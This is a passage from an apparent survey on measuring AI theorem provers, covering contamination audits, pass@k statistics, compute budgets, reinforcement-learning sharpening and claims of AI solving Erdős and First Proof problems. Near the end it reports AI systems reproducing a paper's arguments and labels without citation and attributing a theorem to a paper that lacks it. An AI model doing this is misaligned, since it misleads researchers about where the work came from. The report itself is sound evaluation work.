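| Three | 37 | Removed |
| Four | 56 | Removed |
| Five | 106 | Removed |

In all, they removed 256 theorems, about a quarter of the test. That is a lot for a collection that had already lost nearly half its entries as duplicates, and it suggests that comparing text is not enough to keep a lemma library free of near-copies. The 744 remaining theorems may still include some, since 120 of them had one flag and the five models, which come from the same company, may overlook the same things.

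The effect of this audit on the gain is unknown because *ProofEvolve* gives scores only for the 744 theorems that remained. If relevant examples had raised success on the removed theorems by 20 points, because their answers were more or less in the prompt, the gain on all 1,000 would have been about 8 points, twice the reported figure. The developers ran every condition on the full 1,000, so they could calculate the actual figure from their existing records.

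DreamProver's tests on machine learning theory could use a similar audit. DreamProver learned its lemmas from one part of a benchmark and was tested on another part with longer proofs. Both parts come from the same two Lean libraries, so a learned lemma might be a step in the same development as a test problem. With the learned library, DreamProver proved 95 of the 122 problems, while GPT-5.3-Codex on its own proved 59 in 32 attempts. Some of that difference could come from such lemmas, and some from DreamProver's more elaborate search.

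An audit can also start from the finished proofs. In *Numina Fuse*, seven models tried to prove 52 lemmas from existing projects while the original files were on the same disk, where the agents could have opened them. The developers then compared the solutions with the originals. Each model had between three and eight identical proofs, all one to three lines long, and several models found most of them. Short proofs like these often coincide by chance, so there is no sign of widespread copying. However, this check would miss a model that read a long proof and reworded it.

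### What the successes and the failure have in common

In all three systems, a proof assistant had checked every stored lemma, but having many correct lemmas helped little unless they suited the theorem being proved. About 94% of LEGO-Prover's lemmas never appeared in the prompt of a successful attempt. DreamProver did no better with a cluttered library than with none, and eight random proofs from ProofEvolve's store barely helped.

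LEGO-Prover's lemmas mostly suited the problem that had prompted the system to write them. DreamProver made its lemmas more general and threw out the ones it wasn't using. ProofEvolve did not need general lemmas in its store, because Lean Workbook contains so many similar problems that a worked example of the right technique was often available.

The successful systems also had stronger models, but that probably isn't the main reason for their success. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex a library like LEGO-Prover's, it solved only six more inequalities than it did with no library, compared with 49 more when it had DreamProver's library. The choice of theorems may matter as much as the library. DreamProver learned from inequalities and was tested on them, whereas miniF2F mixes many kinds of problem, and a lemma learned from one kind may not help much with another.

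The same reasoning suggests that libraries should help most in a narrow field whose theorems share definitions, and Li and Zhang have some evidence of this. They asked language models to prove five theorems about generating languages, in 300 runs. Access to their library raised the success rate from 48% to 79%. The theorems were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised published proofs of them. People had helped to decide which definitions and lemmas the library's papers should share. But the runs covered only five theorems, and another five might benefit much less.

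## What many sampled attempts show

A prover can raise its score without a library by making more attempts at each theorem. Most published scores come from tests that allow dozens or thousands of attempts per theorem and count the theorem as proved if one proof is accepted. A high score may therefore come from a model that usually succeeds or from one that almost always fails but succeeds once in many attempts.

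### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model has a chance p of proving a certain theorem in one attempt, and each attempt is a fresh sample from the same prompt. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If p is 0.001, the number of attempts makes an enormous difference:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one proof |
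|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

The formula requires independent attempts with the same chance of success. It does not apply to an agent that reads Lean's error messages between attempts, or to attempts spread over several wordings of a theorem.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

In practice, p is unknown, but a tester could estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n attempts, and put that into the formula. One success in ten attempts gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Such estimates are too low on average. Pass@k rises more slowly at higher p, so an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

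Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an estimator from earlier work on code generation that removes this bias:

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no success. In the example, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate is 0.5. This makes sense because the one success is as likely to be among the five chosen attempts as among the other five.

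The estimate is right on average but can be imprecise. If k equals n, there is only one group, so the estimate for each theorem is either 0 or 1. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) divided 512 attempts per theorem into groups, which gave 16 separate measurements of pass@32 but only one of pass@512.

If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, although the true chance may not be. If a model has a 0.037% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, there is still a 5% chance that all 8,192 attempts will fail. Failure on every attempt therefore suggests that the chance per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700, but doesn't show that the model could never find a proof.

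### What a test average hides

A benchmark score averages pass@k over many theorems, and very different sets of per-theorem success rates can have the same average. Suppose that, on a test of 100 theorems, a model has a 90% chance per attempt of proving each of 80 theorems, a 0.1% chance for each of another ten, and no chance for the rest.

| Theorems | Solved with 1 attempt | With 32 | With 8,192 |
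|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy ones | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 very unlikely ones | 0.01 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 10 impossible ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 80.3 | 90 |

The whole gain from increasing attempts from 32 to 8,192 comes from theorems the model fails to prove 999 times in 1,000, which a headline score of 90% doesn't show.

Real scores show a similar spread. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that their 32-billion-parameter model left 11.9% of the miniF2F test unsolved after 32 attempts. If every theorem had the same chance of success, another 32 attempts would have reduced this to 11.9% of 11.9%, or 1.4%. In fact, 10.2% remained unsolved. Most of the theorems must have been fairly easy for the model, and some extremely hard.

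Brown and colleagues give more direct evidence from 128 school word problems, which do not involve Lean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 84 of them correctly in at least three quarters of its attempts, and five in at most a tenth. A program checks only the final number, and the rare successes might have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers. They judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. On the five hardest problems, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound and one was not. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

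So a rare success need not be an accident, though it may still come from memory.

### Thirteen bits of search

The contribution of repeated attempts can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A prover needs about k attempts to find a proof that each attempt has about a 1 in k chance of finding, so k attempts supply about log₂ k bits of search. Doubling the number of attempts adds only one bit, so 32 attempts supply 5 bits and 8,192 supply 13.

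Blind guessing would need far more attempts. Picking one particular premise at random from the 33,160 available to the average theorem in the 2023 Mathlib takes about 15 bits, and 8,192 random picks would include it only about 22% of the time. If a proof is 100 tokens long and a blind guesser chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,768, each token takes 15 bits and guessing one particular proof takes 1,500 bits. A theorem usually has many proofs, which makes the task easier, but even if 2⁵⁰⁰ of the possible 100-token texts were valid proofs, finding one would take 1,000 bits.

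If q is the chance that a blind guess succeeds and p is the model's chance, the total divides into two parts:

```
log₂(1/q)   =   log₂(p/q)        +   log₂(1/p)
bits needed     from the model       from search
                and its prompt
```

If finding a proof takes 1,000 bits of information, 8,192 attempts supply 13 of them, and the model and its prompt supply the other 987. The exact figures depend on how one defines a blind guess, but in any case repeated sampling works only because the model already concentrates its attempts on a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

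The 13-bit figure applies to independent attempts at a whole proof. A search that uses Lean's feedback during the proof can be much more efficient. If a proof involved 13 choices between two options, and Lean could confirm each choice separately, a search would need at most 26 checks instead of thousands. In practice, stepwise searches gain less than this, because Lean can only confirm that a tactic runs, not that it leads towards a proof.

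### Half-remembered proofs

The model's 987 bits could come from a remembered proof, from general skill, or from both. The success rate alone can't distinguish them.

Suppose one model was trained on a long proof and can reproduce all but 13 details. For each of these, it picks between two equally likely options. A second model was not trained on the proof. It constructs its own argument, but at 13 points it picks at random between two approaches, only one of which will succeed. Each model has a 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192, chance of producing a correct proof in one attempt, and a 63% chance of producing at least one in 8,192 attempts. Because pass@k depends only on p, the chance of success in a single attempt, the two models would have the same average results for any number of attempts.

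A proof found on the 5,000th attempt may still be memorised. A model would recite a proof it remembers well straight away, but it may only rarely produce one it saw once or twice in training. Success on the first attempt is also weak evidence of recall, because a short, generic proof such as `by omega` works for many theorems.

The number of attempts is more useful when it can be compared with the number needed without the suspected source. In the earlier example of a recalled idea that raises p from 0.1% to 1%, the memory is worth 3.3 bits and saves about nine attempts in ten. A tester could see this saving in the number of attempts needed for a first success, but not in the score at 8,192 attempts.

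### Ten thousand attempts with Llama 3

*Large Language Monkeys* was an early systematic study of repeated sampling, and one of its five tasks used Lean. For each of the 130 miniF2F test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 proof attempts from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each prompt contained five worked examples, each attempt could be at most 200 tokens long, and Lean had ten seconds for each tactic step.

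They also replaced every theorem's name with a neutral one such as `theorem6`, because the original name might hint at how to prove it. Renaming removed a possible cue for recall too, but a model could still recognise a problem from its numbers, and ordinary-language solutions to MATH problems were already public.

The share of problems solved rose steadily with the number of samples. GPT-4o solved more than either Llama model when each had one attempt, but with enough samples both Llama models solved more than GPT-4o did with one. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model solved more problems than the larger one. Across many tasks, the curve log c ≈ a·k^b approximated the share c solved with k samples, but it fit noticeably worse for Lean.

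Many of these theorems are easy once stated formally. The example printed in *Large Language Monkeys* is to prove that v = 65, given v = ⅓·b·h, b = 30 and h = 13/2, which only requires substituting the values and simplifying. A model that had learned a few common tactics could find such a proof by chance, without understanding volume or remembering the problem.

### Recent scores and their budgets

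Provers have improved greatly since then. These are miniF2F test scores for open models that sample whole proofs, as *Pythagoras-Prover* lists them:

| Prover | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Highest score without self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% (8,192 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% (8,192 attempts) |
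| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% (2,048 attempts) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.0% (2,048 attempts) |

Agents have since solved the entire test, but these models are easier to analyse because each attempt is a separate sample. Their ranking depends on how many attempts each model gets. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B scores higher with 8,192 attempts than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B does with 32, but the Goedel model scores much higher when both get the same number.

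DeepSeek's model solves about 16 more problems with 8,192 attempts than with 32, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. The model probably has a low chance of solving most of these problems on any one attempt, because with a 10% chance per attempt it would fail all of the first 32 only 3% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also report the scores at each doubling in between. Their 32B model gained 1.7 points from the first doubling but none from the last, between 4,096 and 8,192 attempts. The 8B model gained 0.9 points from that last doubling, or about two problems. This suggests that the smaller model could still find some unlikely proofs, while the larger one had already found most of those it could. But one problem is worth 0.4 points, so the difference between the models' last gains may be partly chance.

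Extra attempts helped more on PutnamBench because the provers had more problems left to solve. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48 of 672 problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 with 32 attempts and 47 with 1,024. Comparing DeepSeek's 47 with Pythagoras's 48 without giving the budgets would be misleading, because DeepSeek had 32 times as many attempts.

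### Why budgets do not convert

Those comparisons at least use the same unit. Jiang and colleagues collected miniF2F scores from across the field and had to leave each budget in its original form:

| System | Score | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| COPRA | 30.7% | One attempt, with up to 100 model queries in 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 63.5% | 32 tree searches, each with 6,400 generations |
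| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65.9% | 256 passes × 32 states × 600 expansions |
| Hilbert | 99.2% | On problems it divided into parts, an average of 548 calls to one model and 391 to another |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Nested rounds of refinement, with no fixed total |

A tree search may generate single tactics, reuse partial proofs and abandon poor branches early, so its steps are not equivalent to whole proofs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that search budgets generally can't be converted to a common pass@N.

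Budgets are open to dispute even when they are counted in tokens. Goedel-Prover-V2 can correct a failed proof twice within one attempt, and in that mode it solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts per problem. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that an attempt using all three rounds generates about 64,000 tokens, so 184 of them generate nearly 12 million. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems with 1,024 fresh attempts per problem, each about 19,000 tokens, or 19 million altogether. By this count, Pythagoras-Prover's budget was over 60% larger.

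The developers of Pythagoras-Prover use a different measure. A language model refers back to all the earlier text whenever it writes a token, so tokens cost more when the context is long. If the prompt has m tokens and the model writes a more, they count the work as

```
m·a + a(a + 1)/2
```

By this measure, Pythagoras-Prover's budget was about 5% smaller than Goedel-Prover-V2's. The formula does not include model size or measure running time. Either count is defensible, but which system had the larger budget depends on the count used.

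The problem is worse for agents. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on textbook exercises in optimisation and numerical mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved 11.70% of the exercises with 32 separate attempts and 44.00% as an agent that could use Lean's feedback and search tools. The agent used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, at least 2.8 times as many as any tested model used for 32 attempts (0.26 to 0.70 million). The gain is so large that feedback probably explains much of it, but measuring how much would require comparing the two at equal token use.

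Long and colleagues instead gave two other agents eight hours for each exercise. M2F solved 143 of 200 and Aristotle solved 125. An equal time limit makes the wait the same for users but doesn't fix the amount of computation, because a system can run many attempts in parallel.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In reinforcement learning for provers, a model attempts many training theorems, Lean checks its proofs, and training makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This usually raises the share of theorems the model proves in one attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches the model to prove new theorems, or only makes the model more likely to produce proofs it could already find. They call the second possibility sharpening. Sharpening should give the trained model an advantage over the original model when both get few attempts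 per theorem, and that advantage should disappear when both get many.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at a problem, but the models they started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while success with 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what the trained one can do.

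The mathematics tests check only final answers, so more attempts may simply produce more lucky guesses. To check this, the researchers read solutions to the hardest school word problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is much harder than guessing a final answer.

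The starting model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained one. This supports the idea that the trained model had not invented new kinds of solution, but the test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts.

Whether a solution counts as "already in" the starting model depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they rest their case on the starting models succeeding within a realistic number, such as 128 or 1,024. This is a good reply for the problems they tested, but it may not extend to longer proofs. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The chance of a complete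 proof then rises from about one in a million to 12%. The starting model would almost certainly fail in 1,024 attempts, while the trained one would succeed within 32 attempts 98% of the time. Training can therefore make a theorem provable in practice even when the starting model already had a good chance of getting each step right.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs

A study by He and colleagues examined the same question in Lean, where guessing the final answer is not enough. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, mostly from Lean Workbook, using the standard method, GRPO. This method samples a group of proofs for each theorem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Training substantially raised the success rate on 200 held-out theorems when the model had 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

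Their explanation starts with the formula for pass@k. Suppose one round of training multiplies the chance of proving each theorem in a single attempt by 1.2. If that chance was 50%, it rises by ten points, but success within 512 attempts was already practically certain. If it was 1 in 512, a single attempt will still almost certainly fail, but the chance of success within 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@k when k is large, training must therefore make the model more likely to produce proofs that it rarely finds.

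GRPO tended to do the opposite. When He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their original probability, they found that training usually strengthened the likeliest ones and rarely strengthened the least likely. To counteract this, they reduced the reward for correct proofs that the model already found likely:

```
reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G   for a correct proof
reward = 0                         for an incorrect proof
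```

G is the number of proofs in the group, and the most likely proof has rank 0. A correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely in the group and almost 1 if it is the least likely.

The original model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems in a single pass with 32 attempts at each. Training with ordinary GRPO during the pass raised this to 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. That version also made two training updates per batch, which helped on its own. Since each theorem was new to the model when it came up, the extra successes must have come from training on other theorems.

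The researchers then trained on a larger set and compared the result with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning model:

| Model | Held-out theorems, 32 attempts | 128 attempts | miniF2F test, 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 83.1% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek's training | 84.8% | 87.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Training with the new reward | 84.3% | 88.8% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

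On miniF2F, DeepSeek's training helped about as much as quadrupling the number of attempts, since the original model needed 128 attempts to match the trained model's result with 32. On the held-out theorems, the training was equivalent to an even larger increase in attempts. Those theorems came from the same collection that He and colleagues trained on, so it is not surprising that their model improved more on them than on miniF2F. DeepSeek has not released its training set, which may have included some of the held-out theorems.

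Lin and colleagues had the same problem while training Goedel-Prover-V2. In later stages of training, the success rate with one attempt rose while the rate with 32 attempts fell, so they averaged the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version. This made the proofs more varied and improved the scores with many attempts.

These results suggest that standard training does a lot of sharpening, but better methods can also help a model find proofs it would otherwise miss at a realistic budget. Sharpening can apply to recall too. If a model recalls a partly memorised proof once in 500 attempts, reinforcement learning on that theorem could make it do so nearly every time. A higher score with one attempt is therefore not evidence that the model relies less on recall.

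### Lean's tactics without a language model

Lean tactics such as `omega`, `simp`, `norm_num` and `nlinarith` can prove many goals with little or no guidance. Jiang and colleagues point out that the share of theorems a system solves partly reflects the automation available to it.

One control is to run those tactics without a language model. For example, trying every sequence of three tactics from a fixed list of 20 takes 8,000 attempts, close to the budget of 8,192. This search also supplies about 13 bits. If it proves a theorem, the prover's success on that theorem is weak evidence of either memory or reasoning.

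Such a search would miss proofs in which a tactic needs a well-chosen argument. In the four-tactic proof of `sum_even`, for example, one tactic needs `r + s`, which is half of the sum. The tester must also decide whether to include `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem matching the goal. It would probably find `Even.add`, so the control would measure library search as well as automation.

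Published solve rates for tactics alone are scarce. The main results for Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover compare only language models. The nearest figures are `tidy`'s solve rates of 23.8% and 5.3% on the two splits of Mathlib. These rates do not apply to miniF2F, which contains different mathematics, or to current versions of Lean, which have different tactics.

The control could change how one reads a score. Suppose a prover solves 60% of a test, and tactics alone solve 40%, all of which the prover also solves. The prover has then solved a third of the theorems that tactics alone could not solve. The two runs should use the same version of Lean, because a new release may include stronger tactics.

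### Training during the test

In test-time training, a system keeps learning while it works on the target theorem. It might generate easier or related theorems, try to prove them, and train on the proofs that Lean accepts before returning to the target. For `sum_even`, these theorems might include the case where a equals b, the sum of three even numbers, and the sum of two multiples of 3.

Training on proofs of variants can take far fewer attempts than repeatedly sampling proofs of the target. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving the target directly, but a 1% chance of proving each of ten variants. It would need about 1,000 attempts to prove all ten. If training on those proofs raised its chance on the target to 1%, another 100 or so attempts would probably be enough. Repeated sampling from the original model would take about a million.

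The updated weights then produce the final proof, but they contain information from a search run during the test. If a variant has almost the same proof as the target, the model may recall a proof it found an hour earlier. By the usual definition this is recall from training, even though no person supplied the proof and it was not in the original training data. Describing what happened at each stage is more informative than labelling the whole success as recall or generalisation.

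Kimina-Prover's result shows how hard it is to tell from a score whether a gain came from a better method or from more attempts. Its largest model solved 87.7% of the miniF2F test with 1,024 attempts and 92.2% with a method that its developers call test-time reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues say this method includes an adaptive search for lemmas and used at most about 42,000 attempts. The gain of 4.5 points is about 11 problems, but the method may have used some 40 times as many attempts. Without a run of the original model with that many attempts, nobody can tell how many of the 11 problems needed the new method.

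As a control, a tester could freeze the weights and spend the same computation on fresh attempts at the target, which would show whether learning from the variants helped. The tester could also put the variants' proofs in the frozen model's prompt. If the model then did equally well, the benefit would come from having those proofs available, whether in the weights or in the prompt. In either case, the system should return to its original weights before each new theorem. Otherwise, proofs learned on one test problem could help it with the next, and its score would depend on the order of the problems.

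## Open problems and the published literature

However many attempts a model makes, it cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. Unsolved problems therefore look like an ideal test, because the tester needs neither the training data nor a second model. The argument runs as follows:

1. No proof of the theorem, or of a close variant, existed before the model produced one.
2. No proof, and no decisive part of one, reached the model.
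3. The result is more than a small step from known work.
4. Therefore, the model generalised.

If nobody has a complete proof, none can have reached the model, but a key idea from an unfinished draft still could have. A proof can also exist without reaching the model, for example because its author has kept it private. The premise about small steps is needed because a model can settle an open question by making a minor change to a published proof, which is closer to recall than to new ideas.

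### Problems that only looked open

Many of the cases are problems that Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom's website collects his problems and marks each one, roughly speaking, as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were marked open at the end of October 2025. The "open" label means only that nobody connected with the site knew of a solution. Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians have spent time on some that others had already solved.

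That same month Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had retrieved existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, which is useful but is not the same as solving the problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Weil deleted the post.

Problem 397 is less clear-cut, because the model did write a proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, including this one, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle formalised them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that problem 397 turned out to be Problem 3 on the first day of the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have learned a solution from discussions of the test. It may also have solved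 the problem afresh, since contestants are expected to do so within hours. The proof therefore can't establish whether the model recalled a solution or found its own.

Google DeepMind screened 700 Erdős problems with Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), 6.5% of the 200 graded candidate solutions, or 13, were "meaningfully correct". Jiang and colleagues also count 13 problems addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Liu counts four autonomous solutions rather than five.

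On either count, earlier solutions were common among the successes. The eight make up about 1% of the problems screened but 62% of those addressed. This may be partly because the system sometimes found a published solution instead of producing its own proof. But one would expect a high share anyway, because a problem that is easy enough for a model is also more likely to have been solved by someone earlier. So when a model solves an obscure problem listed as open, its success is a reason to suspect that the problem had already been solved.

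Terence Tao's public wiki tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems and lists solutions by AI alone separately. Jiang and colleagues count 24 entries for AI results alongside existing literature, 37 for AI work that built on the literature, and 77 for literature searches. The list of solutions by AI alone is provisional, since an entry has to move whenever someone finds an earlier proof.

Other collections have the same trouble. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), which contains both open problems and solved ones for models to rediscover, removed a group theory problem after a second review because its answer was already in the literature. It also moved four problems from the open set to the solved set because of results from 2026, and rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, because that version follows trivially from another well-known hypothesis.

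### Problem 728 and its nearest relatives

Problem 728 has held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the informal argument, Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, and Kevin Barreto operated both.

The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·k!, where k = a + b − n, and asks how large k can be. (A side condition keeps a and b well below n, to exclude easy examples.) The AI proof shows that k can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which turns the question into one about binomial coefficients:

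```
C(m + k, k)  divides  C(2m, m)
```

One can check this by comparing the exponents of each prime p on the two sides. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that have too few carries for some small prime, or for which an unusually high power of a prime divides one of the next k numbers. For large M, these are not all the values in the range, so at least one suitable m exists.

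A forum user called KoishiChan searched for an earlier proof and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier proofs of problems that AI had supposedly solved, which makes this failure more informative. If 8 in 13 such successes have an earlier solution, as in DeepMind's screening, and a good searcher finds 80% of those solutions, then a failed search lowers the chance of an earlier solution from 62% to 24%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a single failed search leaves some doubt.

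It is harder to say how far the proof goes beyond known work. In 2015 Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem, and the idea that digits behave as if random, to show that for any fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost every n. The AI proof uses the same ideas but lets k grow with log n and handles a more complicated divisor. When forum members asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January, five days after the final Lean proof, that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument. The modification would use a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the modified argument, with slightly stronger bounds than those that followed directly from the AI argument.

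The result was a short step for the leading expert, at least once he knew there was something to find. Before then, the step may have been easy to overlook, because the website worded the problem so vaguely that forum members had to agree on what it meant. The proof comes close to what a mathematician would call an extension of Pomerance's method, though it would be wrong to say it was recalled.

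The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is more plausibly a large step. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it with a construction from algebraic number theory, and Liu says that many mathematicians consider the disproof worthy of a top journal because its method is novel. Many people had also worked on the conjecture, so someone would probably have found the disproof sooner if it had only required an easy modification of a known proof. However, the number theory was already known, and only its use on this problem was new.

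### Searching for earlier proofs automatically

Porto built a program, AViD, to do some of this checking. It takes a mathematics paper, uses a language model to restate the theorems in Lean, and searches Mathlib for each one. If it finds no match, it searches two large indexes of informal mathematics. One has 9.2 million statements from the preprint server arXiv and seven other sources, and the other has 8.07 million from journals and textbooks going back to 1826. The program discards the paper itself and any candidates dated later, and a language model judges whether any remaining candidate states the same theorem. AViD also tries to prove the theorems with six automatic tactics, to catch those too easy to count as new.

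Porto tested the program on papers withdrawn because they duplicated earlier results, and the main findings were obstacles to detecting duplicates. A Lean statement can compile without meaning the same thing as the statement in the paper. The duplicated results were often older than the preprint era and missing from the indexes, which no better way of comparing statements can fix. The server also deletes a paper's source files on withdrawal, which makes such tests hard to repeat. The tests used only statements, so they did not cover the program's comparison of the premises that two proofs cite.

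AViD could also misclassify a new theorem as old. The Mathlib search gives no similarity scores, so AViD treats any proved result it returns as a match, even one that only loosely resembles the theorem.

The indexes might well have missed problem 397, since it appeared in a Chinese selection test rather than in a journal or preprint. No search of this kind can determine whether the model was exposed to an earlier proof.

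### Theorems with unpublished proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems whose proofs exist but are unpublished. Each problem is therefore known to be solvable, and the organisers can compare a model's proof with a human one that it should not have seen. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did not check how much help the systems had received. Liu reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Tamara Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, says in a guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, that two systems solved her problem with a published technique that they did not cite.

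The organisers ran the systems themselves for the second batch. They asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that does not retain the data. Contributors used that service to try the candidate problems on several models. The organisers dropped one problem because a model reduced it at once to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. Thirty referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

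The geometry problem that three systems solved by adapting an earlier paper shows how much one can learn from the wording of a proof. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had solved an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands and changed the setting so that nobody could simply cite the published theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. Abouzaid and colleagues report what the referees found:

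| System | Use of Schwartz's paper | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Follows parts of it line by line, with the same terms and the labels B, T, D and H | None |
| UCLA Moonshot | Repeats its arguments, lightly disguised, with the same labels | Cites two older authors but not Schwartz |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Follows the same strategy as UCLA Moonshot | Cites it only as background for the other half of the proof |

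One referee found it "pretty shocking" that the second solution left the paper out. The labels are the strongest evidence of retrieval, because nothing in the mathematics determines which letters to use. But they don't show whether the text came from the weights or from the prompt, since the systems could fetch some papers while they ran. The organisers published the systems' logs, which are more likely than the proofs to show the source.

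The same solutions also contain work that did not come from Schwartz. ProofCouncil's included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

On a problem in computability theory, two solutions used ideas very similar to published work by Dan Turetsky without citing it. The referees thought the systems probably knew this work, partly because the problem shares keywords with the title of one of the papers, but they could not be sure and wrote only "if the AI system was aware". The missing citation is a fault either way. The similarity is much weaker evidence of recall than copied labels, since a system might find the same technique on its own.

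A model's proof can resemble a human proof without that being enough to show recall. Two systems solved a problem about lattices essentially flawlessly, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof followed the same general strategy as the human one. This would have looked like recall if the human proof had been published, but it was unpublished and had taken four or five months of serious work. If the precautions worked, the system found the strategy without having seen that proof, perhaps because the problem has a natural line of attack.

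The systems also failed by retrieving too little. One problem was to determine when a weighted sum of biased coin flips is at least its average value with a certain probability. ProofCouncil proved some new cases but missed the connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sums. A published partial result on that conjecture would have given it a range of further cases. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on a problem in metric geometry. It quoted essentially the theorem it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper that does not contain it.

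The referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. These include rejected solutions, so the figure does not measure the rate of copying.

A test with unpublished proofs can be used safely only once. The organisers published the second batch's problems and solutions together on 10 June 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems under the study's own criterion, with nine complete solutions accepted by model verifiers and one partial result. The human proofs were online by then, so the result needs evidence that neither the models nor their search tools had access to them. In the third batch, from October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The three highest-scoring systems had web search,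 so they could have found closely related proofs, though not the unpublished proofs themselves.

### Sixty-eight open problems in Lean

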